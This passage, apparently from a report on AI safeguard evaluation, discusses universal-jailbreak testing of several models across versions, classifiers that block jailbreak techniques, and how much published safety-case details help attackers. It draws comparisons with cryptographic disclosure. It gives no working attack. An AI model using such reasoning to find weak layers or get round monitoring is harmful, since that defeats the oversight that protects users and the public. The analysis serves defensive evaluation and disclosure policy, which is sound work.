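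Results from fixed prompts are common after a repair. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its new classifier blocked the technique that had led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That is good evidence about one technique, but an attacker would try to vary it. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer may also train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. A tester can detect this by putting harmless requests in the same form. If the model refuses those too, it may not have become any better at recognising harm.

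Figures can become outdated within weeks. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. The July result might still hold, but Timm and colleagues tested filters that Anthropic has since changed. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic announced its successor 69 days later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

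A new model can also be safer in one area and less safe in another. The expert-guided search by Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found about as many on the newer model, or more. A developer should therefore repeat the tests for every harm in the statement, not only for the one it tried to fix. Similarly, when Anthropic replaced some of the tasks for its automated attacker, it ran older models through the new set as well to keep the results comparable.

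Fable 5.1 is also an example of a changed definition. It lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not, so some answers that would have counted as breaks in July no longer do. Anthropic's reason for the change is that this work mostly helps defenders. To compare the two models, testers would have to grade both sets of answers by the same rules.

Even an up-to-date statement may not apply to every customer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company normally keeps conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring, but that eligible customers can for now use the model without this retention. A developer who counts such monitoring as a layer should state a separate margin for these customers.

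### What publication gives to attackers

Most of Heron's statement, including the false-refusal rate, the date and the testers' hours, would be of little use to an attacker. The test results and the information about shared parts are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from them that the classifiers are the main obstacle and that a weakness in one may also exist in the other.

The harm from revealing this depends on what the testers knew. Heron's testers had the full design, so the residual of 4% and the 31 hours already apply to a well-informed attacker. Publication would help attackers who know less, but it wouldn't make either figure wrong. The developer could also ask a second group to work without the design. If that group needed 90 hours, secrecy would add about 59 hours to an attack. A developer who relied on those 59 hours would have to report a different figure as soon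 as the design leaked.

Cryptographers give up less by publishing. A cipher's design is in every program and chip that uses it, so it would be hard to keep secret for long, and most published attacks are unusable against the full cipher. In return, designers get analysis they couldn't buy. Five experts approved Skipjack while it was secret, but outsiders broke a version with half the rounds within a day of the cipher's publication.

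Cryptographers publish complete breaks too. Researchers broke SIKE and found the weakness in HAWK while both were still candidates for standardisation in public competitions. An AI developer usually tests in private, and most outsiders can start only when the product is on sale, when a published jailbreak is immediately useful to attackers. Inviting outsiders to attack the safeguards before release would give developers some of the same benefit at a lower risk, as long as the outsiders report their findings privately.

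AI testers already withhold part of their results. Maple and colleagues publish success rates but not the prompts, templates or code, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect under controlled conditions. They want to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Timm and colleagues gave the complete transcripts only to the affected companies. They expect the idea behind a jailbreak to keep working after its exact wording is blocked, so a developer should not describe a method until the repair also stops variations of it.

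The AI Security Institute suggests that developers show third parties their full justification and publish a redacted version. For Heron, the public version could give the margin, the residual, both kinds of effort and the false-refusal rate, but leave out the rates for separate layers and the details of the shared parts. The company could also publish a SHA-3 fingerprint of the full document, with a long random string added so that nobody can confirm guesses about its contents. A reviewer who later receives both the document and the string can check that the company hasn't altered the document. Other readers would still have to trust the reviewer, whereas anyone with the AES specification can check an attack on seven of its rounds.
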